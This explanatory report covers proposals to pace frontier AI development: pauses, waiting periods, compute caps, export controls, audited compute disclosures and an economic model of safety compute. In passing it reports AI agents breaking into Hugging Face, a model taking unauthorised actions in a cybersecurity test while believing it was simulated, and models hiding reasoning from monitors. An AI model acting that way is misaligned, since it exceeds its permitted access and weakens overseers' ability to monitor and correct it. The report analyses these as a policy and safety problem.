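Such monitors are needed partly because capabilities have advanced. Developers have caught some misconduct by reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Some new safety work therefore goes into replacing a method that is becoming less useful, and Lindsey's team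 does not yet consider the replacement reliable enough to be the main defence.

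## Ways to slow capabilities, and who supports them

When new models weaken the methods that safety researchers rely on, one response is to slow the development of new models. People in the industry call this pacing, which means deliberately delaying when developers reach a given level of capability. By autumn 2026 the heads of most leading AI companies said they supported pacing, but they had not agreed on how to do it. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks this vagueness distorts the debate, because supporters can claim benefits that no actual rule would bring, and opponents can accuse them of wanting things they don't want.

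### The levers

Leicht divides pacing into limits on research resources, safety standards that companies must meet before they continue, and limits on how fast capabilities may rise. A complete pause goes further than any of these, and export controls affect developers abroad.

| Lever | What it slows | What it leaves untouched | What outsiders must check | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Training and experiments that make models more capable | Use and misuse of existing models | That nobody is secretly training a better model | The benefits of better models come later |
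| Release conditions | Public access, and also training if the rule covers it | Unreleased models, if the rule covers only releases | Whether a model is safe enough | Customers wait, including those who would use the model for defence |
| Limits on research inputs | Experiments and training runs | Progress from using the same chips more cleverly | What each chip is doing | Slower research |
| Waiting period | The help that a new model gives in building the next one | Human researchers, older models and sales | Which model did which job | Slower research for weeks or months |
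| Export controls | Developers in the countries that cannot buy the chips | Developers at home | Where the chips end up | Lost sales and worse relations |

In *How to pace the US frontier*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest that a government could enforce a pause in capabilities work by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. Auditors would then only have to look for chips being used for anything else. Taken literally, the rule would also stop any safety research that needs chips, so keeping it in place for long would do harm. Lifland and colleagues see it as a stopgap. Checking a pause in another country is harder. Inspectors can count missile silos, but the data centres that train frontier models also do ordinary computing, as EM360Tech explains.

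If release conditions cover only sales to the public, a company can keep a dangerous model to itself and use it to build a stronger one. Someone also has to judge whether a model is safe enough, and evaluators have no agreed way to do that. Lifland and colleagues suggest that a government might one day limit each company to a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe per month. A company that stayed exactly at that limit for a year would run a total risk of about 11 percent. They consider such a threshold the best system in principle, though it would need more preparation than the others and be the most vulnerable to an incompetent or malicious government.

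The US government has already tried a rough version of this. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks in mid-2026 to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full launch of GPT-5.6. Officials published few rules and explained little, so other developers could not predict what would get a model held back.

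Governments can also limit the inputs to research, for example by capping the share of compute that companies spend on capabilities. Leicht likes the simplicity of such limits but thinks companies could game them fairly easily.

A waiting period targets recursive self-improvement directly. In his November essay on pacing, Dario Amodei proposes that a company may not use a much more capable model to improve later ones for the first 60 to 90 days. Researchers would keep using the previous model, so the wait would delay them by less than its full length. Suppose the old model makes them twice as fast as they are unaided, and the new one three times as fast. In a 90-day wait they would do 180 days' worth of unaided work, which would take 60 days with the new model, so they would lose 30 days. If the new model made them ten times as fast, they would lose 72 days. The same rule therefore slows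 research more as AI systems do more of it.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives median estimates from the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI can do all AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

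The estimates are very uncertain, and those for the longer wait generously assume that every small improvement triggers it. Under Amodei's wording, only a model with "significantly greater capabilities" would trigger it, so a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a rule without this loophole, under which companies could use a model for AI research only some months, perhaps nine, after it finished training. This would also delay when a model could sabotage research or pass its own aims on to its successor.

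In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, quoted in Willison (2026), proposed a different restriction. The company with the best model would promise not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could. Howard says the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, but a rival could use the model to build a better one, and the rule would apply to the rival only after the frontier had moved. The proposal does address the danger that the leading company will use its own best model to pull further ahead, which ordinary waiting periods do not. Howard does not want to slow AI down. He was objecting that Anthropic called for restraint while keeping its best model for its own research.

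Export controls may preserve America's lead over China, which gives American companies more room to slow down, though the controls do not slow those companies directly. Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills for this purpose (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one, because that requires only access to the better model. Anthropic has separately called for a crackdown on distillation "on an industrial scale", in Willison's paraphrase.

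### What people asked for

Outsiders were the first to ask for a slowdown. In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but no leading developer stopped. In 2025 the institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The AI Safety Newsletter reported more than 50,000 signatories.

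In 2026 requests to slow AI development started coming from the companies themselves. On June 4 Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development" (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). It wanted developers to set up a coordinated way of slowing down that outsiders could verify, and promised to bring together officials, researchers and other companies to discuss it (Arab News, *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development*, 2026).

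*Pacing the Frontier*, the July open letter from AI company employees, also sought the option to slow down, without asking anyone to do so yet. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for a slowdown. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* relays a first-day count in which about 10 percent of Anthropic's staff, 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff had signed. The shares are small, but Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, and Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter.

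Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called the letter progress but thought it played down the danger. He would have asked for the option "to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control". Mowshowitz agreed with him about the danger, but thought many fewer people would have signed the letter if it had used the word "stop".

On September 12 Amodei went from asking for an option to asking for a slowdown. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to speed up AI research considerably since about the summer, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet's computers. His plan had three steps:

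1. Companies let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the access of employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with their governments' help.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceX and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the same day that they agreed on the need to slow AI development, as Isaac (2026) reported in *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*. Agreeing on a method was harder. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* describes Altman explaining to his employees three proposals the industry had discussed.

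Amodei's next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), came out on November 30 with five principles for a law. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises them and notes that they would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

- Companies assess the risks each time they begin training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block training as well as releases.
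- Evaluators work inside the companies.
- Companies wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one.
- Models above certain capability thresholds may go ahead only with matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws, and companies to remain liable for harm they carelessly cause, even if they obeyed the new law.

Hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Altman said these limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safety measures, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, dismisses this as a fancy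 way of saying that there are no limits. A limit that can rise may still hold companies back for years, but Downes is right if each company decides for itself when to raise it.

### What has happened since

Companies have taken several steps without waiting for a law. OpenAI paused its frontier training in August and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit them too. Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, paused the general release of new frontier models, and delayed its next big training run by at least six weeks. It began moving more than 100 technical staff from capabilities to safety and security. Anthropic describes these measures as experiments, so it could drop them. Its waiting period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days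 that Amodei wants the law to require of everyone.

Governments have done less. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and that bills have largely stalled in Congress, though Democrats take control of both chambers in January. In an accord on superintelligence, the White House has nonetheless endorsed steps similar to embedded evaluators. It has also agreed with China to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which may help the two governments handle an emergency but does not slow AI development in either country.

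### Whether to pause

Amodei considers a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from the technology, and believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop building it if it no longer believed that.

The AI Futures Project wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. Lifland says this would gain time and show China that the United States was serious, which might make an international agreement easier to reach. If China refused and raced ahead, American companies would resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

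The two sides disagree most about how much safety work remains. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China, so the United States could gain most of the extra time Amodei wants by slowing down alone, but not the many years Lifland wants. This is why Lifland considers an agreement with China probably essential, while Amodei can treat it as the last and hardest step.

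Amodei and the AI Futures Project also disagree about how to slow capabilities. Amodei would block models that lack adequate safeguards. The AI Futures Project prefers to cap compute for capabilities research, because evaluators cannot yet reliably judge whether safeguards are adequate. The cap has a similar weakness, since someone must decide which research counts as capabilities research.

Leicht rejects a pause but thinks even people who dislike safety regulation have reason to support pacing. If AI develops faster than institutions can respond, frightened politicians may shut down a laboratory or take control of the industry. A moderate speed limit now could prevent that. He wants officials to work out good rules in advance, because he expects them to adopt crude ones in a crisis.

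Other critics doubt the companies' motives. Albergotti (2026) argues in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on ever-larger models may no longer be the best way to win customers. The day before Amodei's September essay, Siddiqui (2026) reported in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of compute. A company in that position can serve more customers by training less. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day it announced its delay, so investors did not treat restraint as a serious loss. This suggests that companies may volunteer for the kinds of slowdown that do little harm to their business, though it doesn't make a slowdown a bad idea.

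A related worry is regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to keep out competitors. Applying the rules only near the frontier protects small developers, but it could still help the current leaders, because a company behind them would face the same limits just as it began to catch up.

Companies that slow down together might also break competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back products. Amodei concedes that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman says OpenAI can work on safety without waiting for an exemption, which is true of measures each company takes on its own. A law that sets one limit for everyone avoids the problem because the companies do not have to agree on anything among themselves.

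Slowing capabilities also means losing some of their benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a delay in medical AI would mean more deaths of that kind. The size of this loss depends heavily on the method used. A waiting period lets hospitals use the new model at once, while a pause or a ban on its release does not.

### If only one company slows down

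Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a situation in which everyone may be safer if all the companies slow down, but each company loses by slowing down alone. Critics conclude that if only one company holds back, the only effect is to change which company leads.

How far this is true depends on how close the competitors are. Suppose three companies would reach a dangerous capability in 12, 14 and 17 months:

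| Who slows down | Months until the capability first arrives | Months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 12 | 0 |
| The leader delays by one month | 13 | 1 |
| The leader stops completely | 14 | 2 |
| The first two companies stop | 17 | 5 |
| All three delay by six months | 18 | 6 |

The leader can gain a little time on its own, up to the length of its lead. If it holds back longer, it gains no more time and a rival moves ahead, which may raise the risk if that rival is less careful. American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so Anthropic can manage its 14-day wait, but a year's pause by Anthropic alone would mostly benefit OpenAI and Google.

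The table assumes that no company's choice affects the others' progress or decisions. In practice rivals learn from the leader's models, so they may slow down somewhat when the leader does. They may also copy its restraint. Within days of Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators, Altman called them a "great idea" and promised to follow. But embedding evaluators reduces a company's lead only a little, so this is weak evidence that rivals would copy a long delay.

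The same reasoning applies to countries. Suppose China is nine months behind and an American law delays American companies by six. If Chinese developers are unaffected, the lead shrinks to three months. Lifland and colleagues expect Chinese developers to slow down too, because they would have weaker American models to distil and fewer advances to steal. If that slowed them by two months, the lead would shrink only to five. Tighter export controls could preserve more of the lead. A domestic slowdown can therefore be longer than critics suggest, though it cannot continue indefinitely unless China joins it.

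Amodei sketches several possible agreements with China, which ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) ranks by difficulty. A ban on using AI to make biological weapons would be the easiest. A shared requirement to test models before release would be harder, and a limit on recursive self-improvement harder still. He compares this limit to Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles but left each side able to deter the other. He argues that each country would lose little strategic advantage by going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast". The comparison is weaker for inspections, because a government can hide a training run more easily than a missile base.

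### Whether delayed progress returns in a burst

Leicht thinks that halting AI and later resuming from a worse position would be a "blunder". One reason to expect a worse position is that some inputs to AI progress can accumulate during a pause. If a government bans new training runs for two years but companies keep buying chips, they can train much larger models as soon as the ban ends.

In the earlier example, a two-year delay raised researchers' safety knowledge from 8 units to the 10 they needed. If companies make up 18 months of that delay after the ban, the capability arrives only six months late, and researchers have 8.5 units. The progress would also come in one large jump, giving people less time to notice problems at each level. Christiano expected a similar rebound if developers had held back RLHF.

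A complete rebound is unlikely, because some inputs to AI progress do not accumulate during a pause. Researchers cannot learn from experiments they have not run, or use a model they have not built to help build the next one. The missing models matter more as AI systems do more of the research. Investors might also buy fewer chips during a long pause, which would make the rebound smaller but the economic damage greater. Axios reports that about 40 percent of the American stock market is tied to expectations about AI.

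Nobody has paused frontier AI development for long enough to measure the effect. But the objection is mainly about how a slowdown ends. If a government lifts a pause all at once, capabilities could surge. It could instead allow training to grow by a fixed amount each quarter, or keep a waiting period in place after the pause. Leicht recommends using input limits, safety standards and speed limits in sequence.

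### What to do with the time

Amodei says he saw little sense in the 2023 pause letter because nobody could explain what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of that year could not deceive people or carry out cyberattacks to any significant extent, so studying those dangers in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. Today's models misbehave in these ways, and researchers can learn from them.

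Even short delays can help if safety researchers get the newest models first. Anthropic's waiting period exempts safety and security work, so for 14 days its best model can help with that work but not with building a more capable successor. The automated safety experiments described earlier took two to five days, so a team could run several rounds during the waiting period. This head start helps most with failures that researchers already know how to measure.

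A delay of a few months would hardly help open-source maintainers, who are already far behind on repairs, unless someone also paid for the work. Leicht points out that passing a bill can take longer than a generation of models, so even a delay of several months might not be enough for Congress to respond.

Dean and Larsen estimate that a strict cap on compute for capabilities research, starting in January 2027, would delay runaway AI progress by about a year. They would use that year to put a longer-lasting international agreement in place. They do not expect researchers to make superintelligence safe within the year, and they think the world needs much more time than any one country can gain by itself.

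## Dividing computing power between safety, capabilities and customers

A company that takes compute away from capabilities research can use it to run more safety experiments or serve more customers. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models this choice in his November 2026 paper on frontier compute. He calls moving compute between safety and capabilities "a quantitative form of differential technological development".

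### A model of one company

Gan's company starts with an AI system that can do all its coding and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at nearly every intellectual task. At full speed, it gives 50 percent of its compute to capabilities research, 5 percent to safety research and 45 percent to customers, and reaches the endpoint in 18 months. Its total compute doubles every six months, so a fixed share provides more compute over time.

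Capability, *F*, rises from 0 at the start to 1 at the endpoint, at the rate

d*F*/d*t* = *φ*(*F*) × (*xK*)^*ε*.

Here *K* is the company's total compute and *x* is the share that goes to capabilities research. *φ*(*F*) is how productive the company's current model makes its research, and Gan assumes it rises tenfold by the endpoint. The exponent *ε* is how strongly progress responds to compute. Gan sets it at one half, so progress depends on the square root of research compute.

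Halving the research share therefore cuts the pace to √½, or about 71 percent, of what it was. If total compute stayed the same, the company would finish after 25.5 months instead of 18. But compute keeps growing, so the slower company has more chips when it reaches each later stage, and it finishes only 4.1 months late.

An exponent of one half is close to the 0.45 in Tadepalli (2026), *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, which models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, halving compute alone leaves 73 percent of the pace. But AI systems now do some of the labour, and they run on the same chips. If a cut halved both labour and compute for experiments, progress would halve too. Cutting research compute may therefore slow a company more than Gan assumes once AI systems do most of its research.

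The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. Half of the danger at full speed is state risk and half is step risk. Safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, *S*, that multiplies all later danger by *e*^−*S*. If the remaining danger over the whole period adds up to *H*, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − *e*^−*H*. At full speed *H* is about 1.39, which gives a probability of 75 percent. Halving the danger at every stage would lower the probability to 50 percent.

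Gan assumes that half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, because researchers also learn from studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share of compute given to safety. Doubling that share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up safety learning by only about 21 percent.

### Taking compute from customers or from research

If a company takes compute from customers for safety work, every new model still arrives on time, but customers get less service until the company reaches the endpoint. If it takes the compute from capabilities research instead, customers keep their share but wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for extra service, because once the company reaches the endpoint, it no longer needs capabilities research and could give customers the compute used for it. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn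 before each new level of capability.

Gan compares the two sources by the value of the services customers lose. He assumes this value grows with the square root of compute, so quadrupling the compute doubles the value. He then lets a regulator sacrifice up to 11.5 percent of the services customers would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth. If all of safety's extra compute comes from customers at a constant rate, safety's share can rise from 5 to 14.8 percent, leaving customers with 35.2 percent.

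From there, one more percentage point for safety would have these effects:

| Where the extra point comes from | Share of the 18 months' services lost | Danger removed, with customer funding as 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1.3 percent | 1 |
| Research, if customers can use all the compute freed at the end | 2.1 percent | 1.25 |
| Research, if customers can use none of the compute freed at the end | 1.2 percent | 1.25 |

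Taking the percentage point from research removes 25 percent more danger. That is a poor trade if customers lose about two-thirds more in services, but clearly a better one if they lose slightly less.

The better source therefore depends on how much compute customers can use once the company reaches the endpoint. If they can use 95 percent, their services become 64 percent more valuable at that moment, since √(95/35.2) is about 1.64, and delaying the improvement loses a lot of value. If they can use only 45 percent, the improvement is 13 percent and delay loses little. The two sources are equally good when the improvement is 34 percent, which happens when customers can use 63.5 percent of compute. The extra safety compute should come from customers if they can use more than that, and partly from capabilities research if they can use less.

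Nobody knows whether a real company would be above or below the threshold. Gan cites Anthropic's stock market filing, in which the company describes its compute as a single pool that it can direct to different uses and says that demand has historically exceeded capacity. But the company also warns that it might be left with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, which could happen if chips bought for training work poorly for serving customers.

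### How far the risk falls

Gan gives results for two starting levels of risk, both with the 11.5 percent limit on lost services:

| Plan | Starting risk of 75 percent | Starting risk of 25 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 75 percent | 25 percent |
| Customers fund a constant 14.8 percent share for safety | 58 percent | 16 percent |
| Customers fund safety mainly at the start | 51 percent | 14 percent |
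| Research also gives up compute, and customers cannot use what is freed at the end | 50 percent | 13 percent |

The third plan gives safety research more than a third of all compute at the start and cuts that share to 5 percent by the time capability is halfway to the endpoint. Doing more safety research early helps because the knowledge gained reduces all the danger that follows. Customers also lose less, because the models they miss out on are still relatively weak.

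Lifland and colleagues would rather gain extra time later, when AI systems are more dangerous and can also help more with safety research. Much depends on how quickly safety research improves as models improve. In Gan's model, safety compute should keep falling relative to customer compute unless safety research becomes at least 3.2 times as productive over the period, and even that may not reverse the pattern. Such an increase is plausible in research on failures that automated researchers can measure, given how cheaply they already work, but much less certain for failures that nobody can measure.

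Taking compute only from customers also becomes less effective as they give up more. If customers give up about 35 percent of their services, the best plan that doesn't cut capabilities research still has a 36 percent risk of catastrophe. If they give up 69 percent, the risk is 30 percent. Cutting capabilities research as well lowers it to 21 percent, or to between 14 and 15 percent if customers cannot use the freed compute. A regulator who wants the risk much lower than 50 percent will therefore probably have to slow capabilities research.

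### Which numbers are judgments

The 18 months and the 75 percent risk come from Lifland and colleagues, who offered them "for the sake of example". They also guessed that good regulation could reduce the risk to 40 percent. Gan interprets this as the effect of a 12-month pause at the start and uses it to work out how productive safety research is. His best customer-funded plan leaves a 51 percent risk, but this would be 58 percent if the pause reduced the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause reduced it to 30 percent.

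Gan also assumes what the shares of compute are at full speed, and that three-quarters of the danger comes in the second half of capability growth. Another assumption is that the danger ends at the endpoint, perhaps because a highly capable system that people still control can help them make its successors safe. If the danger continued at full strength after the endpoint, a plan that kept safety's share constant at about 14.5 percent would leave the risk above 99 percent.

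Starting from a risk of 25 percent changes the final risks but not the threshold. Other assumptions can change which source is better:

| Assumption | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 63.5 percent |
| Capabilities research starts with 65 percent of compute | 97 percent |
| Capabilities research starts with 35 percent of compute | 47 percent |
| Progress is directly proportional to research compute | 41 percent |
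| Nine-tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute | 116 percent |
| Extra service loses value faster (fourth root of compute) | 240 percent |
| Extra service loses value more slowly (compute^0.75) | 43 percent |

If the threshold is above 95 percent, research should give up as much compute as customers can use, because safety still needs 5 percent at the end.

Gan finds that the compute for extra safety work should come from research when research initially receives more than 64 percent of all compute. Anthropic's accounts show that paying customers received at most 27 percent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026, leaving at least 73 percent for everything else. That remainder includes free users and some safety work, so the research share could still be below 64 percent. Gan nevertheless concludes that Anthropic should slow capabilities research to free compute for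 extra safety work.

### When safety work also advances capabilities

Gan models capability spillover by assuming that five units of safety compute advance capabilities as much as one unit of capabilities compute. He then supposes that the regulator fixes safety's share of compute at 14.5 percent before knowing whether this spillover exists. By his equation, the spillover would let the company finish only about six days sooner and would raise the risk from 58.0 to 58.7 percent.

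The larger effect comes from increasing safety's share of computing power. Finishing sooner means customers lose fewer services, so a regulator who knew about the spillover could increase that share within the same limit and reduce the risk by another 5.4 percentage points.

The small rise in risk offers only limited reassurance about spillover, because Gan uses one modest spillover rate for all safety work, and a single discovery can sometimes remove a major obstacle to building better models. Gan also assumes that the regulator can see exactly how the company uses its chips. Real regulators would have to rely on company records and on a rule for deciding which research counts as capabilities work.

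### Capping capabilities research

Dean and Larsen start by limiting capabilities research instead of setting a target for safety. Their plan would require frontier companies to disclose how they use compute and then to shift much of it to other work. They illustrate the change with an invented company:

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64 percent | 19 percent |
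| Customer service that also provides training data | 2 percent | about 1 percent |
| Other customer service | 19 percent | 51 percent |
| Checking for misuse | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Other research, including safety | 4 percent | 11 percent |
| Idle | 7 percent | 7 percent |

Customers and safety researchers each end up with nearly three times as much compute. Gan would take compute from research when research's share is above a certain threshold, and the invented company starts almost exactly at that threshold, so both approaches support cutting capabilities research at such a company.

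Dean and Larsen estimate a one-year delay under a slightly stricter cap of 15 percent from January 2027. They call the estimate rough and say they are not very confident in any detail of the plan.

Growth in total compute may explain why such a deep cut would not gain more time. If total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, 15 percent of it will equal 64 percent of the original amount in less than 13 months, after which the company will have more research compute than it started with. For the same cut, Gan's equation gives a delay of about nine months. This is only a rough check on the one-year estimate, because Gan took several of his inputs from the same organisation. A longer delay would require a cap that becomes stricter as companies buy more chips, or one that fixes the total amount of research compute.

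A constant cap also provides most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak. Lifland and colleagues consider this a disadvantage compared with a good system of risk limits, which would slow companies most when the danger is greatest.

### Checking the figures

Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every plan for pacing needs audited records of compute. Even a waiting period for new models works only if auditors can tell that the company isn't running the new model on other chips to do research.

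Dean and Larsen propose four steps:

1. The company logs every job, including who started it, which chips it used and for how long.
2. AI systems and staff sort the jobs into categories and convert different kinds of chips into a common unit.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it did not count as capabilities research.
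4. An outside auditor checks the report.

Larger projects are more likely to appear in the random sample. A project that uses a tenth of the compute allocated outside capabilities research has about a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws, so a company would struggle to hide a large capabilities project there. Many small projects would be harder to spot.

Companies could still leave out some chips or miscategorize work, sometimes without their leaders knowing. Dean and Larsen admit that the basic procedure isn't reliable enough to verify a slowdown, when companies would have the strongest reason to cheat. They think additional checks could keep the error to about 6 percent. If that means 6 percent of all compute, a company reporting 15 percent for capabilities research might really use 21 percent. Under Gan's square-root rule, its research would go about 18 percent faster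 than the cap allows. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish the figures in documents where false statements carry legal penalties, such as financial reports.

An earlier plan from Lifland and colleagues is meant to avoid the need to sort safety research from capabilities research. It would reserve at least 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for safety work whose code and results companies must publish, with limited exceptions. If a company used the safety share for capabilities research, its competitors could copy what it discovered. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid revealing it, which would make those experiments less useful. Lifland and colleagues therefore suggest starting with 5 percent for published safety work and raising the share if the system works.

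Anthropic has begun to release some figures voluntarily. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers compute allocation, how much AI research AI systems do, and how well people oversee those systems' actions. According to Gan, about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute went to safety in the week it measured, based on approximate labels. One week's figures from one company can't show a trend, but auditors can compare them with later reports.

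### Research compute or the size of training runs

Many AI rules apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. In December 2026, however, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish credited much of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He said that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A limit of 10²⁶ operations per training run would therefore not have stopped those models.

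Better algorithms also weaken any fixed limit on computing power over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which puts models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale, estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year.

At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in about 15 months. McCandlish says Anthropic now recommends 10²⁵ as the threshold for regulating large developers' models, but the same progress would eventually make that threshold too high as well.

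A cap on research compute slows the experiments that produce better algorithms. Lifland warns that if a government only delays training runs, researchers will keep improving their methods. Capabilities could then jump when training resumes, and China could steal the unused improvements. McCandlish still considers compute an important foundation of AI research, which suggests that limiting it would slow that research.

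Weak evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Tadepalli reports that METR attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI, but he reduces this to less than half after accounting for the extra research compute Anthropic would have had reason to provide. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot properly check either figure.

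Training size still matters, because some improvements work well only in large runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. A limit on large runs would keep companies from getting the full benefit of such a method.

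OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another limit, based partly on pretraining loss. This measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning teaches it to solve problems and follow instructions. Unlike a limit on operations, it would reflect better algorithms in that first stage. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports his example of GPT-4.5. It had a lower loss than o3, so the limit would have stopped it first, even though it scored only 137 on Anthropic's capabilities index, compared with 149 for o3.

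Kaplan also worries that companies could make the loss look worse without making the model less capable, or shift their effort to reinforcement learning, which may carry a greater risk of misaligned behaviour. Anthropic also replied that companies could spend the waiting time finding better training methods, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). A cap on research compute would cover both kinds of training and the search for new methods. Kaplan would track loss alongside a finished model's capabilities, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

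For the leading companies, limiting research compute therefore looks better than limiting the size of individual training runs. This limit is less useful against a developer who copies their algorithms and trains a model outside the audited system. A commenter in backslashN (2026), *backslashN's Shortform*, worries that if frontier models need so little compute, unmonitored data centres may soon be able to train dangerous ones. Another replies that Anthropic's statement covers only most of its models, so the strongest may have needed more compute.

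Even a training run of 10²⁶ operations requires a large facility, with about 29,000 chips running for 100 days if each performs 400 trillion operations a second. A run of 10²⁵ operations needs only about 2,900 chips for the same period, which would be much easier to hide. Governments that cap research compute at the leading companies would therefore still need to watch for large training runs elsewhere, and for smaller ones as algorithms improve.

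## Whether building frontier AI helps to make it safe

Limits on compute apply to companies that already build frontier AI, but someone who thinks the technology could be catastrophic must first decide whether to build it at all. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a company that trains some of the world's most capable models and, they hope, makes AI safer by doing so. A funder can ask whether a whole company, like a single project, speeds up safety more than capabilities. This is harder to estimate for a large company because it also affects its rivals and its government.

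### The race to the top

Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a race to the top. He describes it as a middle way between building AI too fast, which he thinks is reckless, and refusing to build it, which he thinks would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers. Commercial pressure can push companies to neglect safety, which he calls a race to the bottom. Anthropic wants to show that a company can build carefully and still make money, so that companies start to compete on safety. For example, if a bank refuses to buy AI agents from a developer that doesn't monitor them, other developers have to add monitoring to win the contract.

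Part of the argument is that safety researchers need the strongest models, because some failures appear only in capable systems. In a cybersecurity test by Britain's AISI, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model had at first believed it was in a simulation, and kept believing this even after encountering evidence that it was connected to the live internet. A much weaker model would probably not have got far enough to show this fault.

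A company at the frontier can also use its lead to work on safety. If its nearest rival is six months behind, it can test a new model for three months and still release first. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, argues that companies need a lead and some market power to take costly precautions, and that if the leaders paused now, the companies behind them would catch up and everyone would take more risk. The AI company Mechanize sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent of it.

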